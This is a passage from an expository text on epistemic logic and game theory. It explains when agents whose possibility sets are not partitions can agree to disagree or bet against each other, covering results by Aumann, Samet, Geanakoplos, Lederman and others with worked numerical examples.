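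A comment on the post adds a betting argument. Before the search, Haley would sell for 50 cents a ticket that pays $1 if the coin lands heads. Afterwards she would pay 58 cents on average to buy it back, so she should expect to lose 8 cents. Dorst and colleagues accept that someone can lose money this way when the price depends on their later opinion. But they don't think such a loss clearly shows irrationality, because the bet then differs between states. Someone who satisfies Value will not expect to lose on any series of bets if the bookmaker must offer the same bets in every state and they can always decline.

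## Whether agents with a common prior still agree

Aumann's agreement theorem relies on partitions, and it fails for the agent in the overlap example. This agent and a partner with no information share a prior that makes the three states equally likely. If the agent updates at face value, it gives b a probability of 1/2 in every state, while the partner gives it 1/3. Neither probability changes from state to state, so both are common knowledge even though they differ.

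This can happen even to a careful agent. In *Uncommon Knowledge*, Lederman describes Clarisse, who looks at a rectangle from a distance. An experimenter has picked it at random from six rectangles. Clarisse knows the sizes of all six, but she cannot tell two apart if they differ by at most half a centimetre in each dimension.

| Rectangle shown (cm) | Rectangles Clarisse cannot rule out |
|---|---|
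| 10 × 10 | 10 × 10, 10.5 × 10.5 |
| 10 × 11 | 10 × 11, 10.5 × 10.5 |
| 10.5 × 10.5 | 10 × 10, 10 × 11, 10.5 × 10.5, 11 × 10.5 |
| 11 × 10.5 | 10.5 × 10.5, 11 × 10.5, 11.5 × 10, 11.5 × 11 |
| 11.5 × 10 | 11 × 10.5, 11.5 × 10 |
| 11.5 × 11 | 11 × 10.5, 11.5 × 11 |

We call four of the six rectangles extreme, all but the two middle ones, 10.5 × 10.5 and 11 × 10.5. Whatever Clarisse sees, exactly half the rectangles she cannot rule out are extreme, so her probability for "extreme" is always 1/2. Walter, who sits with his back to the rectangle, always says 2/3. Clarisse is in the same position as someone looking at Williamson's unmarked clock. Her possibility sets satisfy truth and axiom B, and she makes no mistakes in reasoning, but positive and negative introspection both fail.

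### Building up from the smallest sets

Samet proved that if agents share a prior, satisfy truth and positive introspection, and have common knowledge of their posteriors for an event, those posteriors are equal. The result does not require negative introspection, so agents who don't recognize their own ignorance still cannot agree to disagree.

As in Aumann's proof, we start with a public event F. The agent's posterior for A is q at every state in F, and we try to show that the prior probability of A given F is also q. We sort the states in F into groups, putting two states together if the agent knows exactly the same things at both. The groups do not overlap, so it is enough to show that the prior probability of A given each group is q.

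Suppose a possibility set contains no smaller one. By positive introspection, the agent's possibility set at any state inside it also lies inside it, so the two sets are the same. The set is therefore a single group, and A's share of it is the agent's posterior, q. We then move to a possibility set for which we have already dealt with every smaller one inside it. It consists of some earlier groups and one new group, the states at which the agent has exactly this possibility set. A has a share q of the whole set and of each earlier group, so it also has a share q of the new one. We repeat this step until we have covered F.

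For example, suppose someone tosses a fair coin while the ozone scientists work. The ozone layer is either decaying or intact, and the coin lands heads or tails, so there are four equally likely states. If the layer is decaying, the scientists consider only the two decaying states possible. If it is intact, they consider all four possible. Their probability for heads is 1/2 either way. The coin lands heads in two of the four states and in one of the two decaying states, so by subtraction it lands heads in one of the two intact states.

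Subtraction is not possible in the overlap example. The set {b, c} contains b but not a, and the agent's possibility set at b is {a, b}. This earlier group is only partly inside the new set, so we cannot subtract it.

The proof also needs a smallest possibility set to start from, but if there are infinitely many states, the sets might shrink forever. Samet prevents this by assuming that, at each state, everything the agent knows follows from finitely many propositions, together with general rules about knowledge. Some extra assumption is necessary because truth and positive introspection do not guarantee agreement in infinite models, as Samet showed in 1992.

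### Weights that count each state once

Geanakoplos replaced positive introspection with balancedness, which allows a more general kind of addition and subtraction. In his first betting example, {a, b} and {b, c} each get weight 1, which counts b twice, and {b} gets weight −1 to correct this. The overlap agent has no set {b} to subtract, so it cannot make the correction.

Suppose F is public and the agent's posterior for A is q throughout it. For every possibility set C that the agent can have in F, μ(A ∩ C) = q μ(C), where μ is the prior. Multiply each of these equations by the weight λ(C) and add them up. Since the weights count each state in F once and no other state at all,

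μ(A ∩ F) = Σ λ(C) μ(A ∩ C) = q Σ λ(C) μ(C) = q μ(F).

The same holds for the other agents, so every agent's posterior equals the prior probability of A given F. Negative weights caused problems for decisions because they reverse inequalities, but they do not affect this argument, which uses only equations.

Every possibility function that satisfies truth and positive introspection is balanced, so Samet's theorem for finite models follows. Balancedness also holds for some agents who lack introspection altogether. On the twelve-position clock, the only non-empty self-evident event is the whole dial, and each position belongs to three possibility sets, so we can give every set a weight of 1/3. Someone looking at this clock therefore cannot agree to disagree with anyone who satisfies the same conditions, although Clarisse, whose eyesight has the same kind of limit, can.

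However, the theorem needs a correction. Lederman noticed that Geanakoplos's definition of balancedness allows weights on possibility sets that extend outside F, whereas the proof uses only sets contained in F. In an example with five equally likely states, Bob's possibility sets form a partition with cells {1, 2, 3} and {4, 5}. Ann's possibility set is {1, 2} at states 1 and 2, {2, 3} at state 3, {4, 5} at state 4, and {1, 2, 3, 4, 5} at state 5.

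On the original definition, Ann is balanced with respect to {1, 2, 3}, because we can take her largest set and subtract {4, 5}. But at states 1, 2 and 3 she is the same as the overlap agent. At all three states, she gives the event {1, 3} a probability of 1/2 and Bob gives it 2/3. Since {1, 2, 3} is public, they agree to disagree.

Lederman repairs the averaging proof by allowing weights only on possibility sets that the agent has at some state in F. He calls this condition local balancedness. The correction does not affect positive balancedness when truth holds. Since no weight is then negative, nothing could cancel the weight of a set that includes states outside F, so that weight must already be zero.

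If truth holds and the weights do not exist, disagreement is possible. Geanakoplos derives this from Farkas' lemma, a result about systems of linear equations and inequalities. When no weights exist for F, we can assign a number to each state so that the numbers add up to 0 over every possibility set the agent can have in F, but not over F itself. In the overlap example, we can assign 1 to a, −1 to b and 1 to c. These numbers add up to 0 over {a, b} and over {b, c}, but to 1 over all three states. If the states are equally likely and a ticket pays these amounts, the agent always expects it to pay 0, while an uninformed partner expects it to pay 1/3. If the states are not equally likely, we divide each number by the probability of its state to get the ticket's payoffs.

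This converse shows only that the agent would disagree with some partner about some quantity, given a suitable prior, not that two particular people will disagree. If Ann and her partner had the same possibility function, for instance, their posteriors could never differ.

Balancedness is hard to interpret psychologically. Geanakoplos suggests that a balanced agent gives every state in an event equal scrutiny. Lederman replies with an example that has nine states. The agent considers one of them, the central state, possible at every state, and considers each of the others possible only at that state itself. This agent is balanced only because we can give the set containing only the central state a weight of −7. Lederman also proves that no set of axioms in the ordinary modal logic of knowledge picks out exactly the locally balanced possibility functions. Positive introspection therefore remains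 easier to defend than balancedness, even though agreement requires only a weaker condition than positive introspection.

### When only the average is common knowledge

People might know the average of a group's opinions without knowing each person's opinion. In 1986, Richard McKelvey and Talbot Page proved that if agents with partitions and a common prior have common knowledge of their average opinion, they all have the same opinion. Geanakoplos extended this to agents whose possibility sets satisfy truth, positive introspection and nestedness.

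The proof uses his result that such agents do at least as well, on average, as they would with a coarser partition. Let X be a quantity that the agents estimate, and let f be one agent's estimate. Let x be the expected value of X given the public event F, and let E[·] stand for an average over F. If the agent loses the squared error of its estimate, it does at least as well with f as it would by always answering x:

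E[(X − f)²] ≤ E[(X − x)²].

Rearranging this gives

2E[(X − x)f] ≥ E[(f − x)²].

We now add these inequalities for all the agents. The left side of the total is zero because the sum of the agents' estimates is constant throughout F and X − x averages to zero. The right side is a sum of squares, which can be zero only if every agent always answers x.

### False beliefs

Agents with a common prior can easily disagree if their beliefs need not be true. Suppose states a and b are equally likely. The mistaken-belief agent is sure of a in both states, while an uninformed partner assigns it a probability of 1/2 in both. Each agent's posterior is the same in both states, so they have common belief that the posteriors are 1 and 1/2.

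The two agents can disagree without either being wrong. If the true state is a, the confident agent's belief is true and its partner has ruled nothing out. Lederman points out that this disagreement is possible because the partner leaves open that the confident agent is mistaken. He compares them to a dogmatist who is sure that the world is as it appears and a sceptic who thinks the dogmatist may have been rash.

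False beliefs do not always lead to disagreement, though. Lederman's version of the averaging theorem does not require truth, so it covers some agents who are wrong in every state. For example, someone might always misread a warning light, taking hot for cold and cold for hot, while a fair coin lies under a cup. When it is hot, this person considers only the two cold states possible, one for heads and one for tails. When it is cold, they consider only the two hot states possible. These two possibility sets still cover each state exactly once, so this person cannot agree to disagree with a better-informed partner. The mistaken-belief agent, by contrast, has no possibility set that contains b, so no weights can make up for the omission.

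Samet instead restores agreement by keeping positive introspection, requiring every possibility set to be nonempty, and assuming that the common prior gives zero probability to any state at which someone has a false belief. We can then ignore those states and repeat the original proof with the rest. In the mistaken-belief example, the prior must give b zero probability, so the uninformed partner also becomes certain of a.

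His reason is that people who "know" a proposition in this loose sense take it to be true, so their priors should exclude states at which it is false. This plausibly describes how the confident agent sees things after making up its mind. It is much less plausible for the partner, who must share that prior and so must be certain in advance that the other agent will never be wrong. The assumption removes the partner's doubt, which was the only source of the disagreement.

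Sometimes no prior can meet the condition. If there are only two states, a and b, and one agent is always sure of a while another is always sure of b, then one of them is wrong in each state. The prior would have to give both states a probability of zero, which is impossible because its probabilities must add up to 1. So Samet's theorem does not apply to two agents who are always certain of different states, although this is the most obvious case of agreeing to disagree.

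Other authors build a similar assumption into the definition of a common prior. Giacomo Bonanno and Klaus Nehring, for example, require an agent's posterior to equal the prior conditioned on the event that the agent has the beliefs it has. The mistaken-belief agent has the same beliefs in both states, so this event is {a, b}, and the agent can be certain of a only if b had a prior probability of zero. Lederman objects that people ought to condition on their information, not on the fact that they have it. He adds that this definition makes the agents effectively partitional, since only states at which nobody is wrong can have positive probability.

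One might defend the condition by arguing that no rational person expects to become certain of a falsehood. The philosopher John Collins used the reflection principle to make an argument of this kind, but the principle is plausible only for people who are sure that they will learn nothing false. Someone who knows that they might mistake a stranger for a friend has no reason to give that mistake a probability of zero.

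### Common priors that are not commonly known

Lederman argues that people who keep disagreeing need not have different priors, because Aumann's theorem assumes much more than a common prior. Some economists use the theorem to conclude that priors must differ when scientists argue for decades, or jurors for days, and still disagree once everyone knows what everyone else thinks.

The extra assumptions come from how economists build the model. Agents always know whatever is true at every state, so it is common knowledge. If everyone has the prior μ and updates it correctly at every state, then it is common knowledge that they do. Lederman instead assumes the common prior and correct updating only at the actual state, and finds that agreement can fail.

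In one example there are six equally likely states, and the actual state is 1. Arnheim's partition is {1, 2, 3}, {4, 5, 6}, and Diotima's is {1, 2}, {3, 4, 5, 6}. Arnheim gives the event {1, 6} a probability of 1/3 and Diotima gives it 1/2, and both have updated correctly. If Diotima updated correctly in every state, Arnheim would not know her posterior, because he considers state 3 possible and her posterior there would be 1/4. Suppose instead that in states 3 to 6 she would wrongly give state 6 a probability of 1/2 and states 3, 4 and 5 a probability of 1/6 each. Her posterior for {1, 6} would then be 1/2 in every state, and Arnheim's is 1/3 in every state, so both posteriors are common knowledge. They can disagree in state 1, where both have updated correctly, because Arnheim cannot rule out that Diotima has made a mistake.

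The prior itself can also be uncertain. Leo and Ulrich always have the same prior as each other, but which prior that is depends on the state:

| State | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared prior at states 1–4 | 2/20 | 2/20 | 4/20 | 1/20 | 3/20 | 4/20 | 4/20 |
| Shared prior at states 5–7 | 1/12 | 1/12 | 1/12 | 3/12 | 1/12 | 1/12 | 4/12 |

Leo's partition is {1, 2, 3, 4} and {5, 6, 7}, and Ulrich's is {1, 2} and {3, 4, 5, 6, 7}. Leo's posterior for the event {1, 3, 7} is 2/3 in every state, and Ulrich's is 1/2. At state 1, both know which prior they share. But Leo considers state 3 possible, and at state 3 Ulrich would not know which prior they share, so the prior is not common knowledge.

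If a prior represents how strongly a rational person should believe something before any evidence comes in, it is less odd that Ulrich could be unsure of his own. Two physicists can accept that there is a right prior for some theory of space-time without knowing what it is. Likewise, the people in Dorst's examples are unsure what their evidence supports, even though there is a right answer.

Introspection can matter in the same way. Lederman adds two outcomes to the rectangle experiment, in which Clarisse reads a card saying that the rectangle is either 10 × 10 or 10.5 × 10.5. All eight outcomes are equally likely. When she reads the card, she knows exactly what she knows, and she still gives "extreme" a probability of 1/2. Walter now gives it 5/8. They agree to disagree even when Clarisse's introspection is perfect, because Walter considers it possible that she is only looking from a distance.

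The numbers in these examples look contrived because Diotima's bad reasoning has to produce exactly the answer that her good reasoning would. Conversation can partly account for this match. If Diotima announces that her probability is 1/2, her listeners discard every state at which she would have announced something else. The remaining states may well include some at which she reached 1/2 by mistake. The examples show that lasting disagreement does not prove different priors, though they do not explain any particular quarrel between scientists.

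### From opinions to decisions

Bacharach and Jonathan Cave independently extended Aumann's theorem from probabilities to decisions of any kind. They assumed that people are like-minded, meaning that the same information would lead them to the same action. They also assumed the sure-thing principle for mutually exclusive pieces of information. When such people have partitions and common knowledge of one another's actions, they all take the same action.

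In 1990, Yoram Moses and Gal Nachum objected that the assumptions make little sense for agents with partitions. Tarbush (2016) illustrates the problem in *Counterfactuals in “agreeing to disagree” type results* with a woman who always knows whether it is very sunny or raining heavily. She takes an umbrella in either case, for shade or for shelter. By the sure-thing principle, she would also take it if she didn't know which it was. But she knows which it is at every state in the model. The union of two cells is never a cell, so the principle concerns information that she cannot have.

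Like-mindedness has a similar problem. It depends on what Ann would do with Bob's information, but Bob's cell is usually not one of Ann's. They can have the same cell only if that event is common knowledge between them.

Tarbush solves the problem by adding states at which a person knows less. In the umbrella example, the woman considers both sun and rain possible at the new state. She never considers the new state possible, even when she is in it. Everyone else in the model has the same information as before, so they are unaware of her extra ignorance. With such states for every union of cells, the sure-thing principle uses only information that the person could have, and like-mindedness needs to compare only information that both people could have. The agreement theorem follows.

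The enlarged model is not partitional. Truth fails at the new states because none of them is in its own possibility set, and negative introspection fails as well. So to make sense of an assumption about agents with partitions, Tarbush has to describe what those agents would do without partitions. He uses the new states to give the assumptions a meaning, and acknowledges that the proof works mathematically without them.

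He also changed his mind about that meaning. Tarbush (2013), in *Agreeing on decisions*, describes a person who imagines being more ignorant, whereas the person in the later paper is more ignorant. The later version is better, because what someone would do if they didn't know the weather may differ from what they do when they know it and imagine that they don't.

The objection is weaker against Aumann's original theorem. His proof compares each agent's actual posteriors with the prior probability of A given F, which exists even if nobody has F as their information. Lederman makes a related reply for decisions. We can read the decision rule as describing how anyone with certain evidence should respond to it, even if Ann could not have that evidence.

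On this reading, Lederman's stronger sure-thing principle extends the theorem to agents with only truth and positive introspection. Suppose two overlapping pieces of information, E and F, lead to the same action, and so does their intersection. The principle then requires their union to lead to that action too. Conditional probability satisfies this requirement. In the overlap example, b has probability 1/2 given either {a, b} or {b, c}, but probability 1 given their intersection, {b}, so the principle does not apply.

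It is less clear whether decisions in general obey such rules. Lederman describes a businessman who thinks a bookmaker's odds on an election are exactly right. He would bet if he knew that the Republican would win, and also if he knew that the Democrat would win. But because the bookmaker charges a fee, he should not bet while he doesn't know who will win. One can reply that betting on the Republican and betting on the Democrat are different actions, so the principle depends on how finely we describe actions.

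In 2010, Samet proposed another fix, which compares different people's information instead of imagining one person with less. His principle is that if one person knows that another is at least as well informed, and knows what the other is doing, the first should do the same. If everyone else in a group is at least as well informed as one member, that member must do what each of the others does, so they must all act the same way.

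Tarbush's *Generalisation of Samet's (2010) agreement theorem* (2011) extends this result to agents with false beliefs, with an awkward consequence. Suppose one agent is always sure of a, another is always sure of b, and they therefore act differently. If an uninformed third agent joins them, the theorem requires the first two to act alike, although neither has learned anything. The theorem assumes that agents copy anyone they regard as better informed, and the third agent regards both of the others that way but cannot copy both if they act differently. It seems more reasonable to reject this assumption than to conclude that the first two must act alike, because when beliefs can be false, an agent who has ruled out more possibilities is not necessarily better informed.

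### Almost common knowledge

Exact common knowledge is rare, so it matters whether people still agree when they are only nearly certain of one another's opinions. In 1989, Dov Monderer and Samet defined common p-belief, in which everyone gives an event a probability of at least p, everyone gives a probability of at least p to everyone doing so, and so on. They showed that if agents with partitions and a common prior have common p-belief of their posteriors, those posteriors differ by at most 2(1 − p). Zvika Neeman later reduced this bound to 1 − p, so if p is 0.9, the posteriors differ by at most 0.1.

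Neeman's limit has a short proof. Suppose that whenever an event E occurs, Ann and Bob both give E a probability of at least p, Ann's posterior for A is q, and Bob's is r. Let x be the prior probability of A given E. Conditional on the union of all Ann's cells that overlap E, A has prior probability q and E has prior probability at least p. So q is a weighted average of x, with weight at least p, and some other number between 0 and 1. This puts q at most (1 − p)(1 − x) above x and at most (1 − p)x below it. The same is true of r, so q and r differ by at most (1 − p)(1 − x) + (1 − p)x = 1 − p.

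The overlap example breaks this limit because the posteriors differ by 1/6 even though both are common knowledge, which makes p equal to 1. Positive introspection prevents such exact disagreements, but not ones that are nearly as bad. For example, suppose an inspector examines a machine with 90 parts. There is a 10% chance that nothing is wrong, and each part has a 1% chance of being the only faulty one. If nothing is wrong, the inspector knows this. If a part is faulty, the inspector can tell only that either this part is faulty or nothing is.

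The inspector satisfies truth and positive introspection. Taking its information at face value, it assigns a fault probability 0 if nothing is wrong and 0.01/0.11 = 1/11 otherwise. It is therefore common knowledge that the inspector thinks a fault has probability at most 1/11, while a partner with no information thinks it is 90% likely. Samet's theorem does not apply, because the inspector's posterior is not the same in every state. If one possibility set is changed so that the inspector cannot rule out a fault in the first part when nothing is wrong, positive introspection fails and the inspector's posterior is 1/11 in every state. Both agents' exact posteriors are then common knowledge, and they differ by about 81 percentage points.

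Suppose a positively balanced agent satisfies truth, and it is common knowledge that the agent's posterior for A lies between two numbers. None of the weights is negative, so we can multiply the inequalities by the weights and add them up. This shows that the prior probability of A given F lies between the same two numbers. So two such agents cannot have common knowledge that one of them thinks A is at most 9% likely and the other thinks it is at least 90% likely.

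## Whether agents will bet against each other

Two people who openly disagree about a probability can usually find a bet they both like. People with partitions and a common prior can neither openly disagree nor openly bet. Milgrom and Stokey (1982), in *Information, Trade and Common Knowledge*, proved this for markets. Suppose traders dislike risk, agree on how to interpret any signal, and have already traded until no further exchange would benefit them all. Each then receives private information. If it is common knowledge that everyone is willing to make some further trade, nobody strictly gains from it. The only remaining reason to trade is to profit at someone else's expense, so each trader should treat the others' willingness as a bad sign. For a simple bet between two people, the proof adds across cells, as in Aumann's theorem. Each person's expected gain is at least zero in every cell,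 so it is at least zero over the whole public event. Since one person's gain is the other's loss, both expected gains must be zero.

In an example from the same paper, a number from 1 to 5 carries information about whether an event will happen. Bob will pay Ann $1 if the event happens, and she will pay him $1 if it doesn't.

| Number | Probability with the event | Probability without the event | Ann learns | Bob learns |
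|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 1 or 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 1 or 2 | 2 or 3 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 3 or 4 | 2 or 3 |
| 4 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 3 or 4 | 4 or 5 |
| 5 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 5 | 4 or 5 |

If the number is 3, Ann thinks the event is 2/3 likely and Bob thinks it is 1/3 likely, so both want to bet. But Bob would refuse if the number were 1. If Ann had learned "1 or 2", she could therefore infer from his acceptance that the number was 2, where she would probably lose, so she would refuse too. Ann would also refuse at 5, so by the same reasoning Bob would refuse if he had learned "4 or 5". They can then bet only at 3, where each has an even chance of winning and neither expects to gain.

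### Equilibrium without partitions

A Nash equilibrium is a set of plans, one for each player, such that nobody would do better by changing only their own. Geanakoplos extends the idea to players with any possibility functions. Each player i has a plan f_i that gives an action for every state, and the same action for any two states with the same possibility set. In equilibrium, the action that i takes at w is the choice of x that maximises

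Σ μ(v) u_i(x, f_−i(v), v),

where the sum runs over the states v in P_i(w), μ is the prior, u_i is the player's payoff, and f_−i(v) stands for what everyone else does at v.

The players understand one another's strategies, because the formula uses the actions the others would actually take at each state. They misunderstand only their own signals, so a player can be wrong about an opponent's current action only by being wrong about the state. The formula also holds the player's action x fixed at every state v in the possibility set, even if the player's own plan gives a different action at v.

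Such players could not work out the equilibrium by pure reasoning, since they don't understand their own information. Geanakoplos suggests thinking of it as an agreement that nobody wants to break. Brandenburger, Dekel and Geanakoplos consider two ways to interpret the errors in *Correlated Equilibrium with Generalized Information Structures* (1992). Everyone's possibility function might be common knowledge, so that people know they make mistakes but can't help it. They find it more natural to suppose that people are unaware of their own functions. For example, few newspaper readers imagine how an article would have read if the facts had been different. But Dekel and Gul's complaint still applies, because it is odd for people to understand everyone's information except their own.

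### Losing to someone who knows less

Geanakoplos's examples have two players, here called Rose and Colin. Each can accept or decline a bet, which takes place only if both accept. A player who declines gets a tiny sure payment, so neither accepts without expecting to gain.

In the first example, Rose has the possibility sets P(a) = {a, b}, P(b) = {b} and P(c) = {b, c}, and the prior probabilities of a, b and c are 2/7, 3/7 and 2/7. Colin has no information about the state, so Rose knows more than he does in every state. They can make a bet in which Rose wins 1 from Colin at b and loses 1 to him at a and c. As we have seen, Rose accepts this bet in every state because she always expects to win at least 1/5, but she loses 1/7 on average. Colin expects to win 1/7, so he accepts too. It is therefore an equilibrium for both players always to accept. It is also an equilibrium for both always to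 decline.

In the second example, the states are equally likely, and Rose's possibility sets are P(a) = P(c) = {a, b, c} and P(b) = {b, c}. She loses 2 at a and b and wins 3 at c. If Colin always accepts, Rose accepts only at b, where she thinks she has an even chance of winning 3. Colin knows her plan, so he is happy to offer the bet every time, because she will take it only when she is sure to lose. Rose knows that Colin always accepts, but she doesn't realise that she herself accepts only at b.

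The silent-signal agent is safer. Suppose that Rose has P(a) = {a} and P(b) = {a, b}, the states are equally likely, and the bet pays her 1 at a and costs her 2 at b. If Colin always accepted, Rose would accept only at a, so he would lose and prefer to decline. If the bet cost her only 1/2 at b, she would accept in both states and win 1/4 on average, so Colin would again decline.

Colin could try to exploit Rose by learning the state and accepting only at b. This fails because Rose understands his strategy. Although she can't tell that the state is b, she knows that the bet will take place only at b, so she declines.

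### Three thresholds

Geanakoplos's Theorem 3 covers any game in which each player has a safe action with a guaranteed average payoff, and in which the players cannot all do at least that well unless they all play safe. Bets between Rose and Colin fit this description because one player's winnings come from the other. If every player's possibility function satisfies truth, positive introspection and nestedness, the only equilibrium is for everyone to play safe. If one player's function violates any of these conditions, there is a game against opponents with partitions in which betting occurs in equilibrium.

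The proof uses the single-agent result that such a player does at least as well, on average, as someone with no information. With everyone else's plan held fixed, a player with no information could always play safe, so each player must get at least the safe payoff on average. By assumption, all the players can get that much only if they all play safe.

Geanakoplos also applies the theorem to markets, where it holds only if traders learn from prices. That is a strong assumption about people who take their own signals at face value. Traders who don't learn from prices may speculate even if their information forms a partition.

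If the players' actions are common knowledge, Geanakoplos's Corollary 5.1 rules out betting under a weaker condition, that every possibility function satisfies truth and positive balancedness. Rose's possibility function in the second example meets this condition, so she can bet only if the bet is not common knowledge. At b she considers c possible, and at c she would decline. If the bet had to be common knowledge, she would have to accept it in all three states, which she would refuse to do.

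If the players' possibility functions satisfy truth and positive balancedness, and their actions are common knowledge, then we could give them all the same information without changing what they do, so differences in information don't explain their behaviour.

Together with the condition for agreement, this gives three thresholds. Each row of the table applies to agents with a common prior and requires truth as well as the condition listed.

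| What cannot happen | Condition | Meets this condition but not the next |
|---|---|---|
| Common knowledge of different posteriors | Balancedness | Rose in the first example |
| Common knowledge that the players are betting | Positive balancedness | Rose in the second example |
| Any betting in equilibrium | Positive introspection and nestedness | The silent-signal agent, who has no partition |

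Balancedness here needs the correction described in the previous section, which restricts it to possibility sets inside the event in question. *Agreement and Equilibrium with Minimal Introspection* points out that Brandenburger and colleagues had already included this restriction in their definition.

With partitions, we can prove all three results by summing over the cells. The cells don't overlap, so every weight is 1, and a player takes the same action throughout each cell. Without partitions, the three proofs need different conditions.

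Rose's first bet shows why agreement is easier to guarantee than the absence of open betting. Her expected gain on each possibility set, multiplied by the probability of that set, is 1/7 for {a, b}, 1/7 for {b, c} and 3/7 for {b}. Adding the first two and subtracting the third counts each state once and gives −1/7, so the total is negative even though she expects to gain on every possibility set. Agreement involves equations rather than inequalities. If her expected gain were exactly zero on each set, the total would also be zero, despite the subtraction.

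Her second bet needs no subtraction, but she accepts it at b because it would win at c, where she would turn it down. Positive weights cannot correct for this, so ruling out such bets requires nestedness and positive introspection.

### When only an average is known

The same problem arises with opinions. As we saw, people who satisfy truth, positive introspection and nestedness must agree if the average of their opinions is common knowledge, but positive balancedness does not guarantee this. Suppose that a quantity equals −4 at a, 0 at b and 10 at c, and the three states are equally likely. Rose has the possibility sets from her second bet, and Colin has the partition {a, c}, {b}.

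| State | Rose's estimate | Colin's estimate | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 2 | 3 | 2.5 |
| b | 5 | 0 | 2.5 |
| c | 2 | 3 | 2.5 |

The average is the same in every state, so it is common knowledge, but they never agree. This happens because Rose doesn't always know her own opinion. At b her estimate is 5, but she considers c possible, where it would be 2. Geanakoplos notes that if people always know their own opinions, truth and balancedness are enough for common knowledge of the average to imply agreement. We can then group the states by the opinion a person holds, and by the usual averaging argument that opinion is correct for the group as a whole, so each person's estimates are the ones a partition would have produced.

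### Replacing errors with different priors

Brandenburger and colleagues show that we can turn any game of this kind into one where every player has a partition, if we let the players have different priors. The players choose the same actions and expect the same payoffs in both games.

For the silent-signal example, we pair each signal Rose might receive with each state of the ozone layer. A pair gets the prior probability of its state if that state belongs to the possibility set for the signal, and zero otherwise. The possibility set for gamma rays is {a}, so "gamma rays, decaying" gets 1/2 and "gamma rays, intact" gets 0. The possibility set for the absence of gamma rays is {a, b}, so both of its pairs get 1/2. These weights add up to 3/2, so we divide each by 3/2 to get probabilities. Colin has no information but understands how Rose's signals work, so his prior is the correct one.

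| Combined state | Rose's prior | Colin's prior |
|---|---|---|
| Gamma rays, decaying | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| Gamma rays, intact | 0 | 0 |
| No gamma rays, decaying | 1/3 | 0 |
| No gamma rays, intact | 1/3 | 1/2 |

In the translated model, Rose learns whether there are gamma rays, so her information is a partition. If there are, she is certain that the ozone layer is decaying. If there are none, she gives decay probability 1/2, as she did before the translation. Her mistake is now in her prior. With more players, each combined state includes everyone's signal, and each player's prior is right about the others' signals.

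Agents with different priors do not always bet against each other. Rose and Colin have different priors, but Theorem 3 implies that they won't bet on the ozone layer once Rose has her signal.

The translation preserves only what players do after they receive their signals. In the original model, Rose and Colin both give decay a prior probability of 1/2. In the translated model, Rose's prior is 2/3, so they would be willing to bet on decay before receiving their signals. Any positive probability r that Rose gives to gamma rays creates this disagreement, because her prior probability of decay is then r + (1 − r)/2, which is above 1/2.

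We can also translate a model with different priors into one with a common prior. Suppose Ann thinks a coin has a 90% chance of landing heads and Bob thinks it has a 10% chance. We make two copies of each outcome, labelled "Ann" and "Bob". The common prior assigns 0.45 to Ann's heads, 0.05 to Ann's tails, 0.05 to Bob's heads and 0.45 to Bob's tails. If Ann always considers only her own copies possible, and Bob only his, their probabilities for heads are again 90% and 10%.

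This construction can reproduce any difference in priors. Its possibility functions satisfy positive introspection but not truth, since Ann rules out the true state whenever it is one of Bob's copies. Some differences cannot be reproduced if truth holds. For example, two people with different priors can both be certain of winning a bet against each other. If truth held, each would consider the true state possible, so both would have to win in that state, which is impossible.

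### Correlated equilibrium

Brandenburger and colleagues proved these results for correlated equilibrium, which Aumann introduced. The states in a correlated equilibrium don't affect payoffs. They only give players signals to act on, as a traffic light does for drivers. Each player's action must be a best response given their signal. In a generalized correlated equilibrium, the signals need not form partitions.

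In the game of Matching Pennies, Rose and Colin each show heads or tails. Rose wins 1 from Colin if the coins match and loses 1 if they don't. If they have partitions and a common prior, both must expect to get exactly zero in any correlated equilibrium. The following generalized equilibrium lets both expect to win:

| State | Prior | Rose's possibility set | Colin's possibility set | Rose shows | Colin shows |
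|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/5 | {1} | {1, 4, 5} | heads | heads |
| 2 | 3/20 | {1, 2} | {2, 3, 6} | heads | tails |
| 3 | 3/20 | {1, 3} | {2, 3, 6} | heads | tails |
| 4 | 3/20 | {4, 6} | {1, 4, 5} | tails | heads |
| 5 | 3/20 | {5, 6} | {1, 4, 5} | tails | heads |
| 6 | 1/5 | {6} | {2, 3, 6} | tails | tails |

Colin has a partition. He always expects to win 1/5, and on average he does. Rose is certain of winning at states 1 and 6. At the other states she gives herself a 4/7 chance and expects to win 1/7. In fact she wins only 2/5 of the time. States 1 to 3 have the same structure as her first bet against Colin, with state 1 in the place of b, and states 4 to 6 repeat that structure.

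Errors can also help everyone. In another of the paper's examples, three players would each get 3 by cooperating. The third player chooses between two options, A and B. Switching to another action would get the first player 8 under B and 0 under A, and the second player 8 under A and 0 under B. With partitions and a common prior, switching is too tempting, and everyone ends up with 1. But suppose A and B are equally likely, while the first player never thinks B is more than 1/3 likely and the second never thinks A is more than 1/3 likely. Each then expects at most 8/3 from switching, so neither switches, and all three get 3.

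The thresholds for betting also apply here. Suppose that players always know their own actions and satisfy truth. If they also satisfy positive balancedness, players with partitions and a common prior could choose each combination of actions just as often as they do. In Matching Pennies, each of the four outcomes must then occur a quarter of the time. If they satisfy only balancedness, any frequencies are possible so long as no outcome has probability zero. The same is true if positive introspection replaces balancedness, so Rose might satisfy truth and positive introspection and still win only one game in a hundred.

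### Do non-partitions explain anything?

One could conclude from the translation that non-partitions add nothing to our understanding of behaviour. Economists could already describe people who bet because they have different priors, and the new model predicts the same choices. Even errors in calculating probabilities can be rewritten as different priors. Dekel and Gul add that non-partitions make no difference under a less demanding theory of play than equilibrium. That theory assumes only that each player chooses an action that could be a best response, expects the others to do the same, and so on.

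Brandenburger and colleagues draw the opposite conclusion. Most economists are reluctant to assume different priors, because any bet can be explained if the priors can be chosen freely. A theory of errors could explain where the differences come from. It would be hard to guess from Rose's translated prior why she thinks the ozone layer might decay without gamma rays, but it is easy to understand once we know that she never thought to look for them. Geanakoplos adds that properties such as nestedness make it clear which errors are harmless, while the same conditions would be obscure if stated in terms of priors.

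This second reading is persuasive only if we restrict the errors agents can make. Without the truth axiom, possibility functions can reproduce every difference in priors, so they are no more informative than the priors they replace. With the axiom and some knowledge of how a person handles evidence, they do rule some things out. They also suggest a way to tell an error from a difference of opinion. If Rose overlooked the absence of gamma rays, she should change her mind when Colin points it out, but she has no reason to if she believes that the ozone layer can decay without producing any.

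## Common knowledge and reasoning about other agents' reasoning

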